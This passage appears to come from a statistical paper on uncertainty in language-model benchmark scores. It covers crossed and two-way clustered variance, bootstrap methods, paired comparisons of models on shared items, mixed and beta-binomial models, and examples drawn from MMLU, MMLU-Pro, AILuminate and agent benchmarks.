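$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar Y)=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}\times\text{prompt}}}{NV}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}{NVR}.$$

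The item–prompt term is there because a wording can help with some items and hurt with others. The next table gives the shares for 200 MMLU questions with four wordings, and for 141 responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark on which three language models acted as judges:

| Source of variance in the average | MMLU | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between items | 79.9% | 20.8% (within hazard categories) |
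| Choice of model (MMLU) or judge (AILuminate) | 6.7% | 43.8% |
| Items that affect models or judges differently | 10.5% | 16.7% |
| Prompt wording, alone or in combination | 2.7% | 12.4% in combination with the judge, under 0.5% alone |
| Repeated answers | under 0.5% | under 0.5% |

A judge who grades every response is another setting that a whole run shares, and on AILuminate it matters far more than the wording.

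The 2.7% for MMLU applies only to a test of that size. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four wordings, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.7 points between wordings. With 200 questions and one answer each, the naive standard error is 2.6 points, so the choice of wording adds little uncertainty. With all 14,042 questions, the naive standard error is 0.3 points, and an evaluator who used a single wording would need an interval about two and a half times as wide as the naive one to cover other wordings of the same kind.

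The result also depends on which wordings count as the same kind. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the software cut off many responses to it. Scoring the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the share due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. The paper excluded this wording, which is reasonable for a claim about prompts that specify the answer format, but the variance describes only those prompts.

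More data can make coverage worse if the evaluator ignores a shared setting. *Hidden Measurement Error* simulated this with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. The target was the average over three judges and five prompts, but the naive interval used a single judge and a single prompt. Its coverage was reasonable with 100 comparisons but fell to 78% with 2,000, because the interval narrowed around the wrong value.

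For agents, the shared setting may be the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 command-line tasks, the part of the harness effect specific to each model had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The leaderboard's intervals omit this variation because they reflect only differences between reruns of the same tasks.

### Clustering in two directions

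The sandwich variance extends to crossed data. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Robust Inference with Multi-way Clustering*, which became a journal article in 2011, keep the product of two residuals whenever the answers share a passage or a run. An evaluator can get this from three ordinary clustered variances:

$$\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}=\widehat V_{\text{passage}}+\widehat V_{\text{run}}-\widehat V_{\text{passage and run}}.$$

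The last term clusters answers by combination of passage and run. In the passage example, each combination contains five answers. The first two terms both include the pairs of answers within a combination, so the formula subtracts those pairs once. With the true mean and the run share of 0.01, the three terms correspond to design effects of 5.74, 3.79 and 1.84, so the combined design effect is $5.74+3.79-1.84=7.69$.

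Miglioretti and Heagerty (2003), in *Marginal Modeling of Multilevel Binary Data with Time-Varying Covariates*, proposed a three-step variance for GEE when groupings aren't nested. It requires an independent working covariance, so that all three fits give the same estimate. With three crossed groupings, such as items, prompts and judges, the evaluator needs seven fits. The formula adds the variances for the three single groupings, subtracts those for the three pairs and adds back the one for all three together.

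In *Marginal Modeling of Nonnested Multilevel Data using Standard Software* (2007), Miglioretti and Heagerty simulated patients grouped by 30 medical providers and by 50 neighbourhoods. Their model's intercept is the closest equivalent to a benchmark average. Its nominal 95% interval had 77% coverage when they clustered by provider only, 91% when they clustered by neighbourhood only, and 94% when they used both. Results were similarly good with 20 providers and 80 neighbourhoods. They still advise a sensitivity analysis when either grouping has fewer than 50 clusters, and most evaluators have three to five runs.

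With so few runs, subtracting the third term makes the two-way variance too small. In the passage example, even with the usual $G/(G-1)$ factor on each term, the variance would on average correspond to a design effect of about 6.4 instead of 7.69, and a half-width of 8.0 points instead of 8.8. Every run contains the same passages, so subtracting the overall average already removes the variation due to which passages were drawn from all the run totals. The third term still contains that variation, so subtracting the term removes it a second time.

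The estimate can even be negative if the third term is larger than the first two together, for example because four run totals happen to be nearly equal and the passages also vary little. Cameron and colleagues find this rare, and mainly a problem when there are very few clusters and two-way clustering wasn't necessary. They suggest using the larger of the two one-way standard errors instead. *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022) points out that in large samples the two-way variance shouldn't be below either one-way variance, so the larger one-way standard error is a sensible minimum in any case.

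For a complete table with equal passages, a better estimate exists. McCullagh (2000), in *Resampling and exchangeable arrays*, gives the unbiased formula

$$\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}=\frac{s^2_{\text{passages}}}{40}+\frac{s^2_{\text{runs}}}{4}-\frac{s^2_{\text{rest}}}{160}.$$

Here $s^2_{\text{passages}}$ is the variance of the 40 passage averages and $s^2_{\text{runs}}$ is the variance of the four run averages. To get $s^2_{\text{rest}}$, the evaluator takes the 160 averages for single passages in single runs, removes the passage and run effects, and divides the remaining sum of squares by $39\times3$. On average, the three terms correspond to design effects of 5.69, 2.49 and 0.49, and subtracting the third from the sum of the first two gives exactly 7.69. Adding a run matrix to the covariance in the bias-corrected Pearson estimating function has the same effect in this balanced case.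 The formula can still give a negative value, though less easily.

### Can resampling avoid the formulas?

A bootstrap that re-draws single answers ignores both groupings and reproduces the naive interval of plus or minus 3.2 points. In *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, Owen (2007) studied a method that re-draws the rows and columns separately. For the passage example, the evaluator would repeatedly draw 40 passages and, separately, four runs, both with replacement, and average the answers for the drawn passages in the drawn runs.

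Owen was interested in huge tables with most cells empty, such as 100 million film ratings from Netflix. For the Netflix data, the naive bootstrap would understate the contribution of differences between films to the variance by a factor of about 56,000. In such large tables, the pigeonhole bootstrap slightly overstates the row and column contributions and triples the contribution of the remaining noise, so its variance is usually slightly too large. In the passage example, its variance would be about 1% too large on average. This accuracy is partly luck, because two errors partly offset each other. With four runs, the method understates the run variance by a quarter and multiplies the remainder by about 2.5.

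McCullagh proved that no ordinary bootstrap can give the right variance for every such table. If the resampling scheme doesn't depend on the scores, the bootstrap variance is a quadratic function of the scores that can't be negative. But any quadratic estimate that approaches the true variance in all cases must include a subtraction, as the unbiased formula does, so it is negative for some scores.

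Despite this result, with many rows and columns the pigeonhole bootstrap fails only when the row and column variances are zero or very small, and then it overstates the variance by up to a factor of three. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that this bootstrap is valid in large samples under suitable conditions. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (Owen and Eckles, 2011) extends the approach to any number of crossed factors by giving each item, prompt or judge a random weight and multiplying the weights. None of these methods can make up for having only a few runs.

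### Why three to five runs are too few

Suppose the run scores are roughly normal. The next table shows how far the true standard deviation between runs could be from the observed one, with 95% confidence:

| Runs | Lowest plausible value | Highest plausible value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 times the observed one | 6.3 times |
| 4 | 0.57 times | 3.7 times |
| 5 | 0.60 times | 2.9 times |
| 20 | 0.76 times | 1.5 times |
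| 100 | 0.88 times | 1.2 times |

If four runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, an evaluator can conclude only that the true standard deviation is probably between 3 and 19 points.

Testing for a run effect first doesn't help much, because a non-significant result doesn't justify ignoring the runs. Suppose we test, at the 5% level, whether the scores of four runs vary more than they would if answers were independent. The test would detect the run share of 0.01 in the passage example about two-thirds of the time, but an excess like Llama's only about 16% of the time.

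Using a larger multiplier only partly solves the problem. A common rule takes the degrees of freedom from the grouping with fewer clusters, so four runs give three degrees of freedom, a multiplier of 3.18 and a half-width of 14.3 points. That seems too cautious here, because runs contribute only about a quarter of the variance. The Satterthwaite approximation gives about 20 degrees of freedom and a half-width of 9.4 points. According to *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models*, intervals based on the common rule can be seriously unreliable with few clusters, and a wild cluster bootstrap over the grouping with fewer clusters is preferable. But with four runs, the sign-flipping version of that bootstrap can't give a p-value below 12.5%.

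Pooling repeat runs across models can help estimate noise when the models have similar variation between runs. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, trained 16 versions of a small language model twice each, and one of them three more times. Combining the differences between repeats gave 19 degrees of freedom. The estimated noise was about a sixth of the estimate from a method without repeats, small enough to reveal effects that had looked like noise. The calculation assumes that all versions are equally noisy and that their errors are independent. Sengupta notes that the errors may not be independent, because versions with the same seed also received the same training data.

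### Removing the correlation instead of estimating it

The best remedy for a shared sampling seed is to give every answer its own seed, as Ali recommends. This loses no useful information, because evaluators don't need to know how a model performs with one particular seed. They can compute each seed from the run and question numbers to keep the results reproducible. If a shared seed caused the run share of 0.01 in the passage example, separate seeds would reduce the half-width from 8.8 points back to 7.6 without requiring more answers.

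Switching off random sampling is a poor substitute, because greedy decoding makes the model always output the most probable token, and the score then describes a different way of using it. Greedy runs may still differ, too. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, gave an unchanged model the same 200 maths problems twice with greedy decoding. The verdict changed on 16 problems when the software handled 64 requests at a time, and on 4 when it handled them one by one.

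How to treat prompts depends on what the score is meant to describe. If it describes one published prompt, a repetition would use the same prompt, so variance between prompts does not add to the error bar, just as variance between strata does not. If it describes few-shot prompts in general, the evaluator can draw new examples for each answer, which reduces the run term from $0.0021/4$ to $0.0021/800$ because there are 800 sets of examples instead of four.

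That isn't possible when only a few wordings exist, but using several still helps. In the MMLU analysis of *Hidden Measurement Error*, once the evaluator had used all 200 questions, devoting the remaining calls to other wordings roughly halved the error compared with using one wording. Asking each question three times with the same wording gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the best allocation.

A training seed affects how a model learns, for example by setting its initial weights or the order of its training data, so every answer from the finished model shares its effects. Using separate sampling seeds can't remove them. This doesn't matter for the score of one released model, because its weights are fixed. But to claim that one training method is better than another, the evaluator has to train several models.

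Xu and colleagues trained a model on its own answers and counted how many problems it lost the ability to solve for each one it learned to solve. This ratio ranged from 0.55 to 1.53 across training seeds, so a researcher who used only one seed could conclude either that the method does more good than harm or the opposite.

*The MultiBERTs* (2021), which released repeated trainings of the language model BERT, proposed a "multi-bootstrap" for such claims. This method accounts for the seeds used in initial training and in fine-tuning, and for the limited number of test examples. *The Best Second Opinion Is Right Where the Primary Is Wrong* (2026) used a similar crossed bootstrap, which redrew the test items in each round and used the same redrawn items for all seeds and models. Because it had few seeds, it accepted a claim only if a t interval with two degrees of freedom agreed. The interval's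 multiplier is 4.30, so only large and consistent differences pass.

Researchers disagree about whether training seeds belong in the error bar. As Sälevä and colleagues describe, Ulmer and colleagues favour measuring variation over several trainings, while Bethard argues that developers should optimise the seed like any other training setting. Bethard's view suits developers who will release only the best model, if they choose it on separate data, but a claim about the training method itself has to account for the seeds that turned out badly.

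## Does comparing two models on the same items remove the problem?

Most people use benchmark scores to compare models, and evaluators usually give every model the same questions. A hard passage then tends to lower every model's score, so subtracting one score from another cancels part of the noise from the choice of passages. More of that noise cancels when the same items are hard for both models.

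### What cancels

Suppose two models each answer the same $n$ items $K$ times. Write $p_{1i}$ and $p_{2i}$ for their probabilities of answering item $i$ correctly. As before, $B$ is a model's variance between items and $W$ its variance within items. If the items are independent draws and the models sample their answers independently,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar Y_1-\bar Y_2)=\frac{1}{n}\Big[\underbrace{B_1+B_2-2\operatorname{Cov}(p_{1i},p_{2i})}_{\operatorname{Var}(p_{1i}-p_{2i})}+\frac{W_1+W_2}{K}\Big].$$

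If one model is exactly five points worse on every item, $p_{1i}-p_{2i}$ is constant and item difficulty cancels. If $p_{1i}$ and $p_{2i}$ are unrelated across items, their covariance is zero and nothing cancels. The noise from sampling answers never cancels in this formula, because each model adds its own.

Miller recommends this paired analysis and illustrates it with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between the models. Each $B$ is then 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24, so pairing halves the item part of the variance, from 1/6 to 1/12. Miller gives 1/9 instead of 1/12, apparently by mistake, and so concludes that a benchmark without answer noise needs about 969 questions, rather than about 727, for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference.

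Now give the passage example a second model with the same variances as the first. The correlation in this table applies to both the passage effects and the question effects of the two models:

| Correlation between the models | 1 answer per question | 4 answers | Unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.1 | 10.7 | 10.2 |
| 0.5 | 9.6 | 7.9 | 7.2 |
| 0.8 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 0 |

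The entries are half-widths, in points, of the 95% interval for the difference. With four answers and a correlation of 0.8, each model's interval is plus or minus 7.6 points, but the interval for the difference is plus or minus 5.6. A 6-point gap would be significant even though the models' error bars overlap heavily.

The part that doesn't cancel comes from items that suit one model better than the other. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) includes the average of these interactions in a model's score when it ranks 1,348 models on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. That makes sense for a claim about those particular items, where $\operatorname{Var}(p_{1i}-p_{2i})$ drops out of the error bar. For a claim about new items, the interactions are noise and this variance stays in the error bar.

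### Clusters of differences

The table's calculation allows for passages. An evaluator with real data can do so by taking the difference $D_{ci}$ on each question and applying the clustered formula to the differences, as Miller suggests:

$$\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(\bar D)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\Big[\sum_i(D_{ci}-\bar D)\Big]^2.$$

With a correlation of 0.8 and four answers averaged per question, treating the 200 differences as independent would give an error bar of plus or minus 4.3 points instead of 5.6. Pairing removes most of the passage effect, but one model may still be unusually good at a given passage, which shifts all five of that passage's differences in the same direction.

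The same comparison can be written as a regression with one row per model and question. Let $x$ be $+\tfrac12$ for one model and $-\tfrac12$ for the other, and let the mean be $\alpha+\tau x$. With an independent working covariance, the quasi-score for $\tau$ is proportional to $\sum x(y-\alpha-\tau x)$. Setting it to zero gives $\hat\tau$ as the difference between the two models' averages. Each passage contributes to this sum half the difference between the two models' residual totals on that passage. To get the sandwich variance, we square these contributions, add them up and divide by $(n/2)^2$, which gives exactly the clustered formula above.

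Someone who ignores the clusters in this regression treats all $2n$ rows as independent and gets the unpaired variance. With one answer per question, $m$ questions per passage and equal variances, the ratio of the true variance to this naive one is

$$1-\rho_{\text{question}}+(m-1)(\rho_{\text{same}}-\rho_{\text{different}}).$$

$\rho_{\text{question}}$ is the correlation between the two models' scores on one question. The other two correlations are for scores on different questions about one passage, either from the same model or from different models. Shared difficulty makes the naive interval too wide, while each model's own strengths and weaknesses on whole passages make it too narrow. In the passage example with a correlation of 0.8 between models, the three correlations are 0.40, 0.20 and 0.16. With five questions per passage the ratio is 0.76, so the naive interval is about 15% too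 wide. The errors happen to cancel at 11 questions, and with 20 the ratio is 1.36, so the interval is about 14% too narrow.

A common rule of thumb misses the possibility that clustering widens the interval. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, Cameron and Miller (2015) give the variance ratio as roughly $1+\rho_x\rho_u(N-1)$, where $N$ is the number of rows per cluster and $\rho_x$ and $\rho_u$ are the within-cluster correlations of the regressor and the errors. When both models answer every question, $\rho_x=-1/(N-1)$, so the ratio is $1-\rho_u$ and clustering could only narrow the interval. But this approximation assumes that all pairs of rows in a cluster are equally correlated, whichever model they come from. *Standard errors when a regressor is randomly assigned* (2023) has a closely related result for experiments, where the correlation that requires an adjustment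 is between treatment effects, not between outcomes under the same treatment.

### How alike are language models?

Wang measured the variance of the difference for every pair of models on many benchmarks, more than 100,000 pairs. Where models answered each question several times, Wang also split this variance into the formula's two parts, data noise from $\operatorname{Var}(p_{1i}-p_{2i})$ and prediction noise from sampling answers.

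With one answer per question, the total variance of the difference between two models' scores was often close to $p(1-p)$, the variance of a single model's answers. An evaluator could therefore use the standard error of one model's score as a rough standard error for the difference. If the two models have equal variances, the difference has variance $2(1-\rho)p(1-p)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their scores on the same question, so this rule assumes $\rho = 0.5$.

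Wang explains the pattern with a simple model in which both models have the same $p_i$ on each question, and $p_i$ follows a beta distribution with parameters $p$ and $1-p$ across questions, which puts many of them near 0 or 1. The average noise variance, $p_i(1-p_i)$, is then $p(1-p)/2$, and the variance of the difference includes it twice, once for each model.

Kotawala's data support Wang's rule for models that aren't closely related. Across 40 comparisons of five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, pairing reduced the number of questions required by a median factor of 2.15, which implies a correlation of about 0.53. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula is paired.) Correlations between adjacent models in the top ten of an MMLU-Pro leaderboard, however, ranged from 0.45 to 0.99. The correlation between calme-3.1-78b and calme-3.2-78b was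 0.92, so Wang's rule would make the standard error about 2.5 times too large.

The 0.99 correlation also shows that the answers on that leaderboard were almost deterministic. If two models sample independently, the correlation between their scores can't exceed the share of the variance that lies between items, so answer noise can account for at most about 1% of the variance.

### How many answers per item?

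Wang found that paired prediction noise usually exceeds paired data noise at sampling temperatures of 0.7 to 1 (temperature controls how random a model's output is). On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the data standard error was typically less than half the prediction standard error. For two training runs from the same checkpoint, tested on SWE-bench Verified's software-repair tasks, the ratio was about a sixth.

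Sampling several answers per question therefore helps more when comparing two models than when scoring one. If the data standard error is half the prediction standard error, four answers per question cut the variance of the difference by 60%. If it is one sixth, 36 answers per question make the two kinds of noise equal and cut the standard error of the difference to about a quarter of its one-answer value. Once the two kinds of noise are equal, adding questions reduces the variance more than adding answers, although new questions usually cost more to produce.

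The balance between prediction noise and data noise depends on the temperature. On CRUXEval, which tests reasoning about short programs, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total noise hardly changed. Lowering the temperature therefore doesn't substitute for averaging.

To compare data variance with answer noise, the evaluator has to subtract the noise left in each question's average. Without this correction, Wang's estimates of data variance from five answers per question had a relative error of about 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

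Wang didn't allow for clusters, which matters when choosing $K$. In the passage example with a correlation of 0.8, treating questions as independent puts the balance point at five answers per question. Clustering by passage makes the data variance 2.6 times as large, which lowers the balance point to about two.

Enough answers can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. Wang imagines two models answering 100 true-or-false questions, one with a 60% chance of getting each question right and the other with a 61% chance. Averaging many answers to each question would reliably detect the difference, but both models would score 100% if each gave its most frequent answer.

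Evaluators may also be able to cancel some answer noise. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) has different models sample with the same source of randomness. Suppose two models answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% and 65% of the time. Each answer is a single word, which the software picks by the method described earlier, dividing each word's probability by a random number and taking the largest result. Exactly one of the two models would be right 47% of the time with separate random numbers, but only 5% of the time with shared ones. Each question still needs its own seed, or answers within a run may become correlated. Sharing random numbers doesn't change the expected difference in accuracy, but the paper shows that it can change rankings of more than two models based on pairwise preferences, even with unlimited samples.

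### MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects

Kotawala calculated design effects for the differences between models in each of the nine neighbouring pairs in that MMLU-Pro top ten, using the test's 14 subjects as clusters. The median correlation within subjects was only 0.001, as mentioned earlier, but with about 859 questions per subject, the median design effect was 1.88. For calme-2.4-rys-78b and Reflection-70B, ranked fourth and fifth, the correlation was 0.036 and the design effect was 31.5.

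Their scores differ by 6.6 points. Kotawala's counts imply a paired interval of plus or minus 0.9 points without clustering and 4.9 with it, or 5.4 with a t multiplier for 14 clusters. All three intervals exclude zero. Kotawala still classes the pair as unresolved after clustering, because the criterion is an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the observed size. To meet it, the gap must be at least 2.8 standard errors, and this gap is 2.6.

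The number of unresolved pairs depends on the choice of clusters:

| Clusters | Unresolved pairs, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| None, or 14 random groups | 4 |
| 28 half-subjects | 5 |
| 14 subjects | 6 |
| 4 difficulty groups | 9 |

Kotawala also recalculated the result with each subject left out and with the subjects resampled, and nearly always found five or six unresolved pairs. These checks show that the result doesn't depend on any single subject, but they can't show that subjects should be the clusters. The half-subjects aren't an alternative either, because if a subject's questions are correlated, its two halves are too.

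A correlation of 0.036 means that the gap between the fourth and fifth models has a standard deviation of about 9 points across subjects. For a claim about average performance on these 14 subjects, that variation is not sampling noise, so plus or minus 0.9 is about right.

Abadie and colleagues simulated a very similar case in the 2017 draft. The treatment raised the outcome by 1 in 50 of 100 groups and lowered it by 1 in the other 50, and every sample drew individuals at random from all the groups. In one sample, the residuals and the treatment each had a within-group correlation of 0.001, so Cameron and Miller's approximation would have suggested that clustering made no difference, but the clustered standard errors were more than seven times the ordinary ones. Across samples, the ordinary intervals covered the true average 95.0% of the time and the clustered ones 100%.

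As with MMLU, the wide interval is a useful warning that the fifth-ranked model could well be the better one in some other subject. But 14 subjects would be few clusters even if they had been drawn at random, and MacKinnon (2026), in *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?*, warns that no method is reliable in every case. A table of the gap in each subject would probably help readers more than a design effect of 31.5.

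### Comparing several models at once

The moment-based formula extends easily to a whole leaderboard. For each cluster, put the models' residual totals in a vector $R_c$ and calculate

$$\widehat V=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c R_cR_c^{\top}.$$

The variance of the difference between models $j$ and $k$ is then $\widehat V_{jj}+\widehat V_{kk}-2\widehat V_{jk}$, which is the clustered paired formula again. Each pair has its own standard error. With $G$ clusters, the matrix $\widehat V$ has rank at most $G-1$, so 14 clusters can't support a joint test of 20 models.

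*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* instead fits a mixed model, a regression that includes random effects. The score of model $k$ on question $i$ in cluster $c$ is

$$Y_{cik}=\mu+\alpha_k+u_c+\delta_{ci}+\varepsilon_{cik},$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the model's effect, $u_c$ the cluster's and $\delta_{ci}$ the question's. Subtracting one model's score from another's removes both $u_c$ and $\delta_{ci}$, leaving only residuals that the mixed model assumes are independent. It therefore implies a variance of $2\sigma_\varepsilon^2/n$ for every difference, however strongly the differences cluster.

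The paper presents Miller's clustered formula for differences as a special case of this model, but it is one only if the differences are uncorrelated within clusters. In the passage example with one answer per question and a correlation of 0.8, the mixed model would give an error bar of about ±7.0 points instead of ±7.8. Adding a random effect for each combination of model and cluster would fix this.

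The limitation appears in the paper's own comparison of six models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, where the test of whether all six are equally accurate gives $F=4.45$ both with the subject term and in an analysis that accounts only for questions. The omission does little harm there because the sample took questions from all 14 subjects in proportion to their size, making the subjects strata, but it could matter a lot on a reading test.

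The mixed model also gives all 15 pairs the same standard error, 1.30 points, though separate estimates range from 1.13 points for Yi-6B and its chat version to 1.40 for Qwen1.5-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-v0.1. The 1,497 questions are enough to estimate each one separately, so pooling gains little. A model with a random effect only for subjects does worse, with a standard error of 1.57 points, because without the question term it loses most of the benefit of pairing.

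Neither method corrects for the number of comparisons. In the paper's simulation of four equally good models, testing all six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false difference 19% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, reduced this to 4%. In the real data, five of the 15 paired differences were significant before the correction and three after it. One of those three, the difference between Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Yi-6B, just missed the threshold with the mixed model's pooled standard error.

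Correcting for many comparisons without pairing can hide real differences. Chandrahas had only the overall MMLU scores of nine models, so the tests had to be unpaired. After a Holm correction (less strict than Bonferroni) for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. These three gaps were between 0.8 and 1.3 points. If the models' scores on individual questions had a correlation of 0.5, as Wang's rule assumes, and the questions were independent, all three would be significant in paired tests even after the correction.

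## When is a full probability model the better choice?

The mixed model for the six MMLU-Pro models was linear, so it treated right-or-wrong scores as roughly continuous. A generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) instead gives every question a probability of a correct answer. For question $i$ about passage $c$,

$$\log\frac{p_{ci}}{1-p_{ci}}=\alpha+u_c+\delta_{ci},\qquad u_c\sim N(0,\sigma_u^2),\quad \delta_{ci}\sim N(0,\sigma_\delta^2).$$

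Answers are independent once the passage effect $u_c$ and the question effect $\delta_{ci}$ are fixed. Together, these assumptions give a probability for every possible table of 800 answers. A Bayesian hierarchical model adds prior distributions for $\alpha$ and the variances. An error bar on an average over 40 passages doesn't require any of this, but it can help when data are scarce, and some claims do require it.

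### Effects on one item and effects on the average

A GLMM and GEE can give different odds ratios for the same data, even if both models are right. Suppose a new prompt triples the odds of a correct answer on every item, and half the items are easier than the rest:

| Items | Old prompt | New prompt | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 90% | 96.4% | 3 |
| Hard half | 50% | 75.0% | 3 |
| Average over all items | 70% | 85.7% | 2.57 |

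The GLMM estimates the item-specific odds ratio of 3, and GEE estimates the odds ratio for the average, 2.57. The second ratio is closer to 1 because the logit function is nonlinear, and the gap grows as items vary more. If the questions in the passage example had normally distributed effects, an odds ratio of 3 on every question would give an odds ratio of about 1.8 for the average.

The same curvature affects the score itself. With those normal effects, an average accuracy of 70% means that the median question has a success rate of about 84%. An analyst who converts the GLMM's intercept $\alpha$ directly into an accuracy would therefore report 84% instead of 70%. Averaging the probabilities over the random effects corrects this, and both methods then give a 15.7-point increase in the average for the prompt in the table.

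A share of variance on the logit scale doesn't translate directly into a correlation between scores. In a simulation in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, clusters of about 12 questions accounted for 0.3 of the variance in difficulty on the logit scale. The clustered standard error was 1.4 times the naive one, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 between scores in the same cluster. Using 0.3 in the design-effect formula would have given a ratio of about 2.1.

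### What the extra assumptions buy

Keller and colleagues fitted generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs) to the scores of 22 language models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the GLMM's intervals for accuracy on new questions were narrower than those from question averages, though the two methods gave similar scores. NIST notes that this gain depends on the GLMM being well specified.

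The GLMMs also showed a difference between tasks with similar average scores. The models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about tables and one on whether arguments are logically valid. They answered any given table question more consistently than any given logic question, and the table questions varied more in difficulty. This difference can be found without a GLMM, because two tasks with the same accuracy have the same total variance, $p(1-p)$, and the Pearson estimating function can split it into variance between questions and variance within them.

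Partial pooling is harder to reproduce with second moments alone. Suppose a benchmark has many topics, the average accuracy is 70%, and answers within a topic have a correlation of 0.1. On one topic the model gets three questions out of three right. The raw score is 100%, with a standard error of zero. If topic accuracies follow a beta distribution, a correlation of 0.1 gives the average the weight of $1/0.1-1=9$ answers, so the estimate for the topic is

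$$\frac{3+9\times0.70}{3+9}=77.5\%.$$

With 30 right out of 30, it would be 93%. Pooling reduces the typical error across many topics, but it also pulls a truly exceptional topic towards the rest, and three answers are too few to tell whether that has happened.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends multilevel Bayesian models for evaluations with fewer than about 20 data points and provides software to fit them to benchmark and agent results. The case for these models is strongest for expensive agent tests, where a single task can cost hundreds of dollars.

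Their comparison of methods is less convincing, because the conventional alternative is mostly a t-test on scores that have already been averaged. They list as advantages of multilevel models that they accept raw scores, unequal group sizes and several levels of nesting, but the quasi-score and the Pearson function accept all of those too. The remaining advantages of multilevel models are partial pooling, the use of prior information, and direct probability statements, such as the chance that an AI model's true accuracy exceeds a safety threshold of 25%.

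Those advantages depend on the prior and the random-effect distribution, which small datasets can hardly test. Bowyer and colleagues found good small-sample coverage for a Bayesian interval, but its model matched their simulated data. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a statistics package for small AI evaluations, acknowledges the appeal of Bayesian methods for small samples but uses frequentist ones. Fitting can also fail without an obvious sign. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison* warns that fitting a mixed model to weakly clustered right-or-wrong data can give a cluster variance of exactly zero, which implies no clustering even though the data are clustered.

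### Overdispersion in AIME and Toolathlon

Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, applied a full model to AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a test of agents that use software tools. They started from the Rasch model of educational testing, in which the log odds of success equal the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. They then let the success rate vary around that prediction. If agent $i$ makes $n_{ij}$ attempts at task $j$ and the Rasch model predicts $p_{ij}$, the number of successes follows

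$$y_{ij}\sim\text{BetaBinomial}\big(n_{ij},\ \kappa p_{ij},\ \kappa(1-p_{ij})\big).$$

This adds a correlation of $1/(\kappa+1)$ between attempts, so a small $\kappa$ means strong overdispersion. The extension fitted both benchmarks markedly better than the plain Rasch model. The ranking of agents hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.995. But Buran and Čadek found that standard approaches substantially understate the uncertainty, which matters when deciding whether one agent is really better than its neighbour in the ranking.

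Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, got a similar result when ten language models searched source code for 95 known security flaws, four times each. The beta-binomial version beat the binomial one by 155 units of log predictive density, with a standard error of 21. A small $\kappa$ means that repeated attempts agree more than independent coin flips would, although *HoF-Bench* describes it as meaning they agree less.

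This kind of overdispersion can arise even if the attempts don't influence one another. The Rasch model assumes that no task suits one agent particularly well. If one does, the agent will succeed at it repeatedly, and the beta-binomial model will account for the unexpected successes through $\kappa$. Ali's experiments, in which separately seeded answers were almost independent, make this explanation quite plausible for simple questions. Attempts could also be correlated because agents share a server or a changing website, and one batch of attempts per task isn't enough to distinguish the two causes.

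To estimate one agent's average score, the evaluator doesn't have to separate the two kinds of variation, because treating each task as a cluster puts both into the task totals. A model with agent abilities and task difficulties is more useful for comparing agents that attempted different tasks, or for choosing which task to run next.

### Does similar wording mean correlated scores?

Some benchmarks have no labelled passages or topics, so the evaluator doesn't know the clusters. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* infers them from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Its Bayesian model treats the number of clusters as unknown and groups prompts with similar embeddings. All prompts in a cluster share one success rate, and the final score is the unweighted average of these rates across clusters.

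The paper tested the model on four sets of attack prompts from Garak, a security-testing tool. Two small language models answered each prompt 25 times. Using the prompts' wording reduced the error in predicting results on held-out prompts by 4% to 73%.

How tightly the prompts cluster is a poor guide to how much it helps. The paper measures clustering with the Hopkins statistic, which is near 0.5 for randomly scattered points and near 1 for strong clusters. For the language model Mamba-2.8B, the results ran the wrong way:

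| Attack prompts | Hopkins statistic | Error with one common success rate | Error with embedding clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a text | 0.88 | 22.5 | 21.7 |
| Terminal control codes | 0.76 | 45.5 | 12.2 |

The Hopkins statistic uses only the text of the prompts, not the scores. "Is 91 prime?" and "Is 97 prime?" are almost identical, but a model that answers yes to both gets only one right. A model can also fail very different prompts for the same reason. Siska and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, found that correlations between prompts were not random and could change model rankings. Similar meaning and common points of failure each explained part of the pattern.

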